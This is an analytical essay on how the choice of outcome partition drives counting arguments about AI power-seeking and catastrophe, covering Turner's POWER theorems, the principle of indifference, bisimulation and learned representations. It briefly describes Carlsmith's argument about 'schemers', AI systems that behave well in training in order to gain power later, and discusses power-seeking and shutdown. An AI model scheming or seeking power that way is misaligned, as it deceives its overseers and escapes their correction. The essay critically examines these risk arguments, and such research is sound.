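With a correlation of 0.99 and normally distributed private components, it takes about 10¹⁶ wrapper directions, instead of three, to make the two choices equally likely to be optimal. So a theorist who treats similarity as correlation can split the candy outcome in any ordinary way without changing the result much. The result does depend on the correlation, though. At 0.9, a million directions would make taking the candy optimal with probability 72 per cent.

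Exact physical detail is still a problem if the private parts are normally distributed. An everyday object can have something like 2 to the power 10²⁰ microstates. If an agent could choose freely among that many near-duplicates, the best would be about a billion standard deviations above the shared value, and the agent would again almost certainly choose candy. Only the bound prevents this, so a theorist who claims that physical detail doesn't matter has to claim that an agent never values two sufficiently similar outcomes very differently. This is plausible for an agent with a goal like making paperclips, but false for one whose goal depends on whether a single bit in a computer's memory is 0 or 1.

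The permutation argument ignores how similar outcomes are. Turner's theorem can be applied to rearranged versions of a whole distribution, including this one. Almost every way of rearranging the million wrapper directions and the three other outcomes puts chocolate, the hug and the nap among the near-duplicates, and makes three arbitrary wrapper directions independent of everything else. Most of these versions favour taking the candy. But they also make a nap nearly equivalent to a north-pointing wrapper, which is a good reason not to give them the same weight as the original.

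### How many bits does a safe goal need?

A recent argument about catastrophic risk also depends on how outcomes are grouped. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who can't write down everything they want, so they give a very capable agent an approximate reward function that depends only on outcomes. The researchers ask how much information about the designer's real preferences this function must contain for the agent to perform safely.

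The answer depends on how attainable each outcome is. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 assumes that the designer's true rewards are IID across outcomes, and that they are independent of what the environment makes possible. If the agent performs at or above a chosen safety threshold, then

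information needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the performance we could expect from a capable agent with an arbitrary objective. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between two coin flips. The first coin's probability of heads is the threshold. The second's is the average performance under the best objective chosen without any information about the designer or the environment, plus half a standard deviation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits.

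Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/p as the length of a contingency plan. A designer might describe one safe outcome, but the agent may find that it can't bring that outcome about. If each safe outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, the designer has to list about a million before the agent can expect to find one that it can reach. With D at 2.3 bits, the bound is then 2.3 million bits. The paper's main example is an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the entire course of future prompts, data and logs. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of them. (In the paper's own simplified calculation, however, the information needed to pick out some safe outcome depends on what fraction of outcomes are safe. If one in a hundred is safe, it takes fewer than seven bits, even if a full description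 of each would fill a terabyte.)

Because it assumes IID rewards, this bound is as sensitive to detail as the candy count. Recording more detail in the logs splits each outcome into many and can make every one of them less attainable, which raises 1/p even though the agent's abilities and the designer's wishes haven't changed. Marklund and colleagues recognise a limitation of assuming IID rewards, which is that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Theorem 2 therefore groups the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are IID. They present this as an approximation to the more realistic case where similar outcomes have strongly correlated rewards. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring about some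 outcome in that cell.

Grouping could therefore make the bound much smaller, but Marklund and colleagues argue that if the factor is in the millions or billions for single outcomes, it will be for cells too. They consider a deterministic environment, where an agent that knows the environment either can or can't bring about a given outcome. They say it is natural to expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, every environment that makes one outcome in a cell attainable makes them all attainable. The cell is then exactly as attainable as any one of its members, and the factor stays the same.

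But outcomes can be equally attainable on average without being attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell has a million members, and each is independently attainable with probability one in a million. The probability that at least one is attainable is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If no other cell is more attainable than this one, the factor falls from a million to about 1.6, and the bound on the information the designer must supply falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

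Which case is closer to the truth depends on how the members of a cell differ. Suppose they are software logs that differ only in a timestamp, and the environment allows only one of a million possible timestamps. Each complete log is then attainable with probability one in a million, but the agent can always produce some log in the cell, so the factor for the cell is 1. Now suppose every log in the cell records the software running without a fault for a hundred years, which is possible in only one environment in a million. Even if the timestamps could vary freely, the factor would be at least a million, because every log in the cell requires those hundred years without a fault.

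Grouping outcomes therefore changes little when the outcomes in a cell share whatever makes them hard to attain, but it changes a lot when they are hard to attain only because each includes so much incidental detail. The terabytes in the software example come largely from prompts, data and logs, where much of the detail is probably incidental. Even so, a small bound wouldn't show that a safe objective is easy to specify, because Theorem 2 gives only a minimum and the designer may need far more information.

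## Does counting outcomes rest on the principle of indifference?

Giving every outcome an independent draw from the same distribution treats the outcomes alike because we know nothing that distinguishes them. John Maynard Keynes named this reasoning the principle of indifference in 1921. His principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), is that if we know of no reason to expect one of several alternatives more than another, they are equally probable relative to that knowledge. A century earlier, Pierre-Simon Laplace had defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of "equally possible" cases.

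The classic difficulty with the principle of indifference is that alternatives with equal probabilities in one partition can have unequal probabilities in another. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from Keynes, a critic of the principle. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we don't know which, so each gets a probability of 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", only two alternatives remain, and the probability of France rises to 1/2. The probability of taking the candy rose from 1/4 to 1/2 in the same way when a theorist merged chocolate, the hug and the nap into one outcome.

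### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a version with a continuous quantity in the chapter *Indifference* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. How probable is it that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 centimetre? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But an edge is shorter than 1 centimetre exactly when the area of a face is less than 1 square centimetre. Face areas go up to 4 square centimetres, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

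Cutting the range of lengths in half gives two cells, one for cubes with sides shorter than 1 centimetre and one for cubes with longer sides. Cutting the range of volumes into eight equal cells puts all the shorter cubes in one cell and spreads the longer ones over the other seven.

Most commentators say that such problems are badly posed because they don't specify which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen replies that this gives up the principle altogether. The principle was meant to supply probabilities when information is missing, and someone who already knows which quantity to treat as uniform doesn't need it.

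### Jaynes's answer

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that the principle could be rescued if we were indifferent between whole problems rather than between events. If a problem's statement omits something, such as the unit of length, people who fill the gap differently still face the same problem and must give the same answer.

Van Fraassen works out that if changing the unit makes no difference, the weight of the interval from a to b has to be proportional to log b − log a. For a cube with an edge between 1 and 3 centimetres, the probability that the edge is shorter than 2 is then log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. In terms of area, the probability that a face between 1 and 9 square centimetres is smaller than 4 is log 4/log 9, which is the same number because squaring doubles both logarithms. Volume also gives the same result.

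The original question still has no answer, though, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero. Cubes with sides between 0 and 1 centimetre therefore have infinite weight, and so do those with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres.

The problem is worse for mixtures. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each, and we want the probability that at least half is water. The logarithmic rule gives about 0.27 when applied to the proportion of water, 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water, and 0.73 when applied to the proportion of wine. Jaynes admitted that he couldn't solve a problem of this kind and suggested calling it overdetermined, because its statement leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every invariance.

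Jaynes's main example was Joseph Bertrand's problem of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Three natural methods of choosing the chord give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes derived 1/2 by requiring that the circle's orientation, size and position not matter, then confirmed the predicted chord lengths by tossing 128 broom straws at a circle on the floor. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that the same three symmetries can produce any of the three answers, depending on how we imagine someone picking the chord. Jaynes had imagined someone tossing straws, and 1/2 is the right answer for that method.

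### Does the permutation argument escape?

Turner and colleagues' permutation argument counts the rearranged versions of a goal. It uses the same swaps from which Jaynes derived the principle of indifference for finitely many alternatives, but it doesn't assume that any distribution over goals is correct. In Norton's account of Jaynes's derivation, if we know nothing about which of n alternatives is true, swapping the labels of any two should not change our beliefs. Any two alternatives must then be equally probable, so each has probability 1/n.

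*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by a probability distribution over utility functions that stays the same when we permute the outcomes. Under any such distribution, if ties never occur, each of n outcomes has a 1/n chance of being the agent's favourite. In the candy example, this gives the candy a 1/4 chance without assuming that rewards are independent. Counting outcomes therefore applies the principle of indifference to which outcome the agent likes best.

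A defender can answer that Turner and colleagues need no such symmetrical distribution, because their result holds for every starting distribution, however lopsided. They compare two states across all the rearranged versions of a distribution, and prove that the state with more options has more POWER in at least as many versions as the other state does. Suppose we start from the certainty that candy has a reward of 1 and everything else 0. This distribution has four versions, one for each terminal state that could get the 1, and waiting has more POWER in three of them. No starting distribution would give candy more POWER in a majority of its versions. The objection that the principle of indifference picks out one distribution as special therefore doesn't seem to apply here.

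I think the defence succeeds for the theorem and fails for the forecast that people want to base on it.

 

A forecaster who is certain that the agent wants only candy will predict that it takes the candy, and she regards the other three versions as false. To turn the vote into a prediction, she would have to give all four versions equal credence, which is the principle of indifference again, applied to rearrangements. The average of the four is then a symmetrical distribution, because permuting the outcomes again only changes the order in which we add the versions up. Any other starting distribution would give the same result, because equal weighting removes any differences in probability between the outcomes.

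The defence also takes the set of rearrangements for granted. If a theorist splits the candy state into a million states, one for each direction the wrapper could face, no rearrangement can swap the candy as a whole with chocolate, because it would have to pair a million states with one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that more symmetries in an environment can strengthen the tendency, but a theorist can add symmetries on either side by splitting states there.

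Card shuffling shows what would settle how to divide outcomes for counting. Jaynes points out that a question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the pack before the shuffle, so the answer has to be the same for all 52! possible orders. Redescribing the cards doesn't change the odds. We could split "ace of spades on top" into two outcomes by recording which way up the ace lies, but its probability would still be 1/52, not 2/53, because shuffling moves whole cards. Jaynes adds that keeping part of the original order through a shuffle takes a "microscopic" degree of control, which is why ordinary players produce the predicted frequencies. No known step in training an AI system shuffles values among outcomes like this. If one did, we could look at which outcomes it moved as units. Designers are also trying to control where the values end up, unlike ordinary players shuffling cards.

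Norton instead concludes from the paradoxes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution. Someone who knows nothing about where the man comes from should have the same degree of belief in "France", "Ireland" and "the British Isles", somewhere between certainty and disbelief. Merging or splitting alternatives then changes nothing. But the same must hold for goals. "The agent likes candy best" and "the agent likes one of the other three best" get the same degree of belief, so someone ignorant of the agent's goals has no reason to expect it to wait, or to take any other particular action.

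### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments about AI

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope brought this dispute into the debate about AI risk in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticized an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Carlsmith argued that many different goals could motivate scheming, while a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers for training to find. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern as drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, where we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith's argument counts possible trained systems and the power-seeking theorems count outcomes, but both counts need a partition.

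Belrose and Pope parody counting arguments with the example of a neural network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that get those 992 right give wrong answers elsewhere. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks generalise. Belrose and Pope attribute this failed prediction to the principle of indifference. They argue that the principle seems to work for dice because people design dice to land on each face equally often. If we divided the outcomes more finely, by the die's orientation in space, the principle would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner. If we used the coarsest division, in which an event either happens or doesn't, it would give every event a probability of 50 per cent.

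Belrose and Pope also consider a restriction proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If the factory's machine is set by edge length, then length explains volume, and the answer for the cubes is 1/2. Belrose and Pope don't accept this restriction, and they argue that it wouldn't help with AI anyway, because a system's goals describe its behaviour rather than explain it. Even if goals do explain behaviour, Huemer's rule would hardly justify treating outcomes as equally likely, because what an AI system values depends on its training and its network, which are more basic variables.

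One reply in the discussion of the essay is that the parody should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Many settings implement the same function, and simpler functions have more settings. Suppose 900 settings implement one function that adds correctly, and 100 others each implement a different function that fails on new problems. Only 1 of the 101 functions adds correctly, but 90 per cent of the settings implement it. This defends counting by using a finer partition, and there is a reason to use it, since training acts on parameters. But it doesn't follow that training is equally likely to reach every setting.

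Another commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a short specification leaves more bits free to take any value. A third granted that "you always need some kind of measure", but held that on every reasonable measure most goals differ from what people want. A critic asked what counting contributes if the weights determine the result. The best answer is the third commenter's claim, which would make the choice of partition unimportant. But that claim needs an account of which measures are reasonable. In the candy example, a measure that gives each wrapper direction equal weight and one that ignores wrapper direction give opposite results.

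### Freedom of choice

Counting can depend on a partition even where nobody assigns probabilities. Welfare economists have asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms leave only what they call the "naive principle of simply counting" the options. The axioms are:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
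- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

An example with five options, a to e, shows how counting follows. The sets {a} and {c} rank equally by the first axiom, so {a, b} and {c, b} rank equally by the third. {b} and {d} also rank equally, so {c, b} and {c, d} do too. Therefore, any two pairs with no option in common rank equally. Since {b, c} ranks above {b}, adding a to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, b}, which ranks equally with {d, e}. Repeating these steps ranks sets of any size by their number of options.

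Suppose a traveller can go by train, by red bus or by blue bus, and the buses differ only in colour. The train alone and the red bus alone offer equal freedom. If we add the blue bus to each, the axioms imply that a choice between a train and a bus offers no more freedom than a choice between two buses. If each colour counts as a separate option, a company with buses in a hundred shades could offer more freedom than all other forms of transport combined. The third axiom is the doubtful one, because adding the blue bus to the train adds a great deal of freedom, while adding it to the red bus adds almost none.

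### Weighting options by diversity

One repair is to measure how varied the options are. *On Diversity* (Weitzman, 1992) starts from the distance, or dissimilarity, between each pair of objects. To find the diversity of a set, we remove one member, take the diversity of the rest, and add the distance from the removed member to the nearest of the others. We do this for each member and keep the highest total. Suppose the two buses are at distance 1, the train is at distance 10 from either, and any single option on its own has diversity 10. The two buses then have a diversity of 11, and the train with one bus has 20. All three together have 21, so the second bus adds only 1.

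*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) defines the diversity of a set as the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one member has. If being a bus and being a train are worth 10 each, and being red and being blue are worth 1 each, the red bus and the blue bus together score 12, while the train and the blue bus score 21, so colour adds to diversity but much less than vehicle type does.

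Neither method makes splitting harmless by itself. In the candy example, suppose candy, chocolate, a hug and a nap are worth 10 each, and each wrapper direction is worth 1. The waiting side scores 30 and the candy side scores 10 plus the number of directions, so the candy side still scores higher once there are more than 20 directions. To prevent this, the theorist has to divide a fixed total among the directions. If that total is 1, the candy side never scores more than 11, however finely the directions are divided. Weitzman's method has a similar problem if every pair of directions is a distance of 1 apart. If neighbouring directions get closer together as their number grows, the candy side's score still rises without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of that number.

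So these methods need a list of weighted attributes or a table of distances before they can start. The attribute weights can also be read as a probability distribution over goals. Suppose an agent wants exactly one attribute, and the probability that it wants a given one is proportional to that attribute's value. In the transport example the values add up to 22, so the two buses can satisfy the agent with probability 12/22, or 55 per cent, and the train with the blue bus can do so with probability 21/22, or 95 per cent. Under this reading, diversity is an average of how well an agent can do across a range of goals, much as POWER is. We can ask travellers how much they care about the colour of a bus, but the theorist has to supply the weights for an AI system whose goals nobody knows yet.

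## Do the laws of the environment single out one way of grouping states?

A theorist who doesn't know what an AI system wants may still know how its environment works. If the environment's laws grouped states by themselves, she could count outcomes without asking about goals. Computer scientists have a standard test for whether a partition fits the laws, called bisimulation (or lumpability, for models without actions). It allows two states p and q to share a cell if, for every action a and every cell B, they have the same probability of leading to B:

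Σ P(r | p, a) = Σ P(r | q, a), where both sums run over the states r in B.

If a partition passes, someone who knows only the current cell and the action can predict the next cell as well as someone who knows the exact state.

Suppose a room has a switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone at each step, and a light that goes on and off at alternate steps whatever the agent does. The four states are up and lit, up and dark, down and lit, and down and dark. A partition that keeps all four separate passes the test, because each cell contains only one state. A partition with a single cell for everything also passes, because every action leads from that cell back to itself with probability 1.

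Three partitions between these extremes also pass. We can group the states by the switch, by the light, or by whether the two match ("up and lit" or "down and dark"). Flipping the switch preserves a match because the light changes at the same step. Leaving the switch alone turns a match into a mismatch and vice versa. So the current cell and the action again determine the next cell.

The other ten ways of dividing the four states fail. For example, one partition puts "up and lit" in its own cell and the other three states in a second cell. "Up and dark" and "down and dark" then share a cell, but leaving the switch alone leads from the first to "up and lit" and from the second to "down and lit", which are in different cells. The laws rule out most partitions, but the five that remain have one, two, two, two and four cells.

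The two extreme partitions pass in any MDP whose actions are the same in every state. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls the relation that keeps every state separate "the least interesting" bisimulation, but a theorist who insists on full detail needs it. In the candy example, the theorists who counted one candy state, a million wrapper directions, or just "candy" and "no candy" all used partitions that pass, yet they put the probability that waiting is optimal at 3/4, almost 0 and 1/2 respectively.

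### What the partition has to preserve

The laws single out one grouping once the theorist specifies which differences between states it must preserve. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) start with an "initial partition" that groups states by some basic distinctions, such as whether a state satisfies a goal or how much reward it gives. Their algorithm splits any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching some group, and repeats until no such group remains. They prove that every initial partition has exactly one coarsest refinement that needs no further splitting.

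If the initial partition separates the two positions of the switch, the algorithm stops immediately with two cells. If it separates only "up and lit" from everything else, that distinction forces others, and the algorithm ends with each of the four states in its own cell. The agent can reach "up and lit" from "up and dark" by leaving the switch alone and from "down and dark" by flipping it, but can't reach it from "down and lit" in one step. If the initial partition makes no distinctions, the algorithm returns a single cell containing all four states.

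This procedure helps least with terminal states, which are the states counted in the simplest counting arguments. A terminal state leads only to itself, so the algorithm never splits two terminal states that start in the same cell. Whether terminal states that differ only in wrapper direction end up grouped together therefore depends on whether the theorist grouped them together at the start.

Bisimulation is also only one of several standards for merging states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings five of them into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises it. All five apply to an MDP that already has a reward function.

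| What merged states must have in common | Is a policy that is optimal in the merged model also optimal in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probability of reaching each cell (bisimulation) | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under optimal play | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | Not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which the state also includes a colour and a counter. If each has ten values, every square has 100 versions. Preserving the optimal value of every action requires the colour but not the counter, which leaves ten versions of each square. Preserving only the best action and its value leaves one version. Preserving the best action alone merges squares that share a horizontal position, but planning in that model can then produce a bad policy. So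 even with known dynamics and one known goal, the number of states depends on what the modeller wants to do with them. The three coarsest standards also refer to optimal behaviour for that goal, so we can't use them to count outcomes for an agent whose goal is unknown.

A further difficulty is that two situations in real environments are hardly ever exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact methods then have nothing to merge, and study approximate ones instead. But if we merge states that are only approximately alike, there can be more than one coarsest grouping. Suppose three states lead to a certain cell with probabilities 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and we may merge states that differ by at most 0.05. We can merge the first with the second, or the second with the third, but not all three. These two partitions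 are equally coarse, and the dynamics give no reason to choose one over the other.

### Thermodynamic macrostates

Physics already groups microstates into macrostates in a way that seems not to depend on anyone's goals. We describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, and those descriptions support reliable predictions. But macrostates don't quite pass the test of bisimulation. Under deterministic laws, the test requires all microstates in one macrostate to lead to the same next macrostate. A spread-out gas has rare microstates that violate this, because from them the gas would gather again in half of its box.

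The number of macrostates depends on how precisely we record the macroscopic variables. Recording temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees to the nearest degree gives 101 possible outcomes, and recording them to the nearest tenth gives 1,001. Macrostates also omit much of what goals are about. Two computer disks can have practically the same mass, temperature and energy but contain different files. We could add the files to the macroscopic variables, but thermodynamics doesn't require this.

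### States that the agent can control

Another approach keeps only what the agent can affect. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, build on a model by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues that splits each state into two parts. The controllable part, s, includes whatever the agent can change and whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. The exogenous part, e, follows its own course:

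P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × Tₑ(e′ | e).

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses the same division to study how systems can learn about actions from video.

Lamb and colleagues' algorithm, AC-State, receives only observations and actions. A neural network sorts each observation into one of a finite number of cells. The system then predicts which action the agent took at one moment, using the cell at that moment and the cell some steps later. Training rewards accurate predictions and the use of few cells. A television in the background doesn't help predict the action, so the network learns to ignore it.

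AC-State recovered all nine positions of a real robot arm that moved between them. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reproduce images, merged positions that looked similar. In another test, nine agents each moved through a separate maze. When trained on one agent's actions, AC-State recovered that agent's position and discarded the other mazes. This approach therefore yields a count without anyone having to specify what the arm is for.

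But the detail that AC-State discards mostly doesn't affect a count of options, since an agent can't choose among states that it can't influence. The detail that caused problems in the earlier examples was controllable. An agent that can point a candy wrapper in a million directions has a million controllable states, even if nobody cares which way the wrapper points.

A record of past actions is even worse, because it directly reveals the earlier actions that AC-State is trained to guess. Suppose an agent has two buttons that only update a display of its last ten choices. The display has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and AC-State has to distinguish all of them because each of the ten entries reveals a different one of those actions. By this count, this agent has over a hundred times as many outcomes as the robot arm.

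The mathematical guarantee also excludes the cases on which arguments about shutdown depend. Lamb and colleagues assume finitely many controllable states, deterministic transitions, and a limit on the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. They acknowledge that this limit rules out irreversible changes, "such as a robot becoming permanently stuck or damaged". It therefore rules out terminal states whenever there is more than one state. The display satisfies all these conditions, since ten presses can produce any sequence.

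Their definition of "exogenous" is also strict, covering only what can never interact with the agent. The television qualifies if we describe it by the programme on its screen, but not if we describe it by its atoms, because the moving arm disturbs the air and the air disturbs the television. In an atomic description, almost nothing can be discarded.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found mistakes in the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues had argued that looking D steps ahead is enough to separate all controllable states if each is at most D steps from any other. Levine and colleagues give an example with four controllable states and D = 3 in which AC-State merges two states because only a four-step comparison would distinguish them. They prove that 2D² + D steps (21 in this example) are enough unless the dynamics run in a fixed cycle. To handle cycles,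 they also require the current cell and the action to predict the next cell.

That addition is bisimulation for deterministic transitions. Putting every state in one cell would satisfy it, and the algorithm avoids that result only because it must also guess the agent's actions. Evidence about those actions therefore keeps the states from all being grouped together, as rewards do in Dean and Givan's initial partition.

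Levine and colleagues also show that there can be more than one smallest controllable partition. We can illustrate their four-observation example with the switch and the light. One partition groups states by the switch's position, so flipping the switch changes the cell and leaving it alone doesn't. Another groups them by whether the switch and the light match, so leaving the switch alone changes the cell and flipping it doesn't. In both partitions, the rest of the state alternates by itself. Both give two outcomes, but they differ in which action changes the cell.

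Someone who wants the switch up when the light is on and down when it is off needs the partition based on whether the switch and light match, because the switch's position alone doesn't show whether the goal is met. Someone who just wants the switch up needs the partition based on the switch's position. The partition that keeps all four states separate works for both goals. It also meets the definition of a controllable representation, though it isn't a smallest one.

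### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell start from prediction instead of control, and ask when two observers must have a concept in common. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), Alice and Bob each have a statistical model of the same environment. They make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of a room. Each also uses a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

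- Mediation: once we know its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. We can measure it from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the exact state of one chunk gives us no more information about a distant one.

The main theorem assumes that both observers' latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he chose, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction holds because Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Alice's variable, which can be read from either of them. For the other direction, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable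 must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so they must have the same number of values (when that number is finite). This proposal comes closer than the others to a partition that observers would have to share. It also handles microscopic traces well. An agent's movements may leave a record in the motion of nearby air molecules, but nobody could recover that record from a distant part of the room, so it isn't part of a natural latent variable for those two regions. The display of the last ten button presses would be excluded for the same reason if nothing else, including the agent's memory, kept a copy.

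The theorem doesn't settle the case of the candy wrapper, however. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of whatever the agent ended up with. If only one photograph shows which way a wrapper points, the natural latent variable has four values: candy, chocolate, hug and nap. If both show it, to a precision of a million directions, those four values no longer explain everything the photographs share, and the natural latent variable has 1,000,003 values. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have agreed on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, but here the count depends on which photographs they choose.

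Natural latent variables don't always exist, and in practice the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately. The amount of error allowed then affects how many values the variable has. Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The exact bias satisfies mediation, but nobody can read it from a single batch. You can usually tell from either batch whether heads came up more often than tails, but this doesn't satisfy mediation because, even given that fact, 90 per cent heads in one batch suggests a similar share in the other.

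We might compromise by rounding the bias. Rounding to the nearest 10 per cent gives 11 possible values, and we can usually recover the right one from a single batch. Rounding to the nearest 1 per cent gives 101 values, which explain the link between the batches better but are harder to recover. Finer rounding therefore meets one condition better and the other worse, and the theorem doesn't determine how finely to round.

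Even with an exact natural latent variable, we have terms for describing states but can't yet count an agent's options. The theorem doesn't involve actions, so we can't use it to work out which values of the variable an agent could bring about. It also allows Bob's variable to be much finer than Alice's, as long as he can translate his into hers. And even if they agree completely about temperature, their agreement is no reason to think an agent is as likely to want 19 degrees as 20.

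### Do separately trained models develop the same representations?

Wentworth and Lorell are encouraged by signs that different neural networks learn similar concepts. The best-known version of this idea is Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it as the claim that models' internal representations become more alike as the models get better at their tasks, even when they differ in architecture, training data and objective. If that were true of all capable systems, a theorist could use the categories those systems converge on to identify outcomes.

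Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models the same inputs and comparing the patterns of activity inside them. One measure, neighbour overlap, checks whether the inputs most similar to a given input in one model are also the most similar to it in the other. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs and gives a score of 1 for a perfect match.

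*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar representations are across language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Trained models had a CKA of 0.612, while models with random parameters had 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture the models share, and training makes them less similar, so we should be cautious about high scores. The paper concludes that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently.

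The apparent agreement also depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. After calibration, neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but most of the rise in CKA disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibration can itself remove the rise when applied to the best match across all the models' layers. They studied dozens of pretrained vision and language models and thousands of training runs of two theoretical models, and regard global convergence as an open question. They argue that the rival hypotheses differ in how strict their criteria for alignment are, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

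When language models agree, they may have learned the same patterns of word use rather than the same divisions in the world. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models. Concepts with related topics formed clear clusters in three of them, but synonyms did so in only one, Mistral. Learning which words tend to occur together explains this pattern better than a deeper agreement about meaning does, although the paper leaves the question open.

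An agent's outcomes depend on what its actions do, so a more relevant test would compare models that predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this area as largely unexplored. It proposes using both neighbour overlap and stitching, which means connecting part of one network to part of another and checking whether the combination still works.

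Even if two models matched perfectly on any of these measures, the theorist would still have no partition. Both might rate candy with the wrapper pointing north as very similar to candy with it pointing south, and very different from a nap. That gives us distances between outcomes, but it doesn't tell us whether to count two outcomes or three. A theorist who assigns correlated values to similar outcomes could use the distances to measure similarity, but she would still have to decide how strongly to correlate the values of outcomes a given distance apart.

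### What a capable agent has to know

There is a theoretical reason to expect some agreement among capable agents, because they all have to cope with the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a later version of *General agents need world models*, show how accurately an agent's behaviour reveals the environment's transition probabilities. Their algorithm offers the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", and its choices show which alternative is more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

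√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition probability of 1/2 can be recovered to within about 0.07. For a transition probability of 0.001, the error bound is about 0.005, almost five times the probability, so a capable agent may know very little about rare events. An agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned any of the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that don't observe the whole state and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

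The original theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. A model with a shutdown state that the agent can't leave doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does the candy example. The states are an input to the proof, because the goals used to test the agent refer to them.

The room with the switch and the light and the two-state model that records only the switch both satisfy the assumptions. An agent that is good at every goal about the switch must contain a model of the switch, but it may have no information about the light. If the agent can also achieve goals that involve the light, researchers can recover a model with all four states. Richens and colleagues note that researchers who look for world models inside a network also either assume a set of states or use a separate method to find one.

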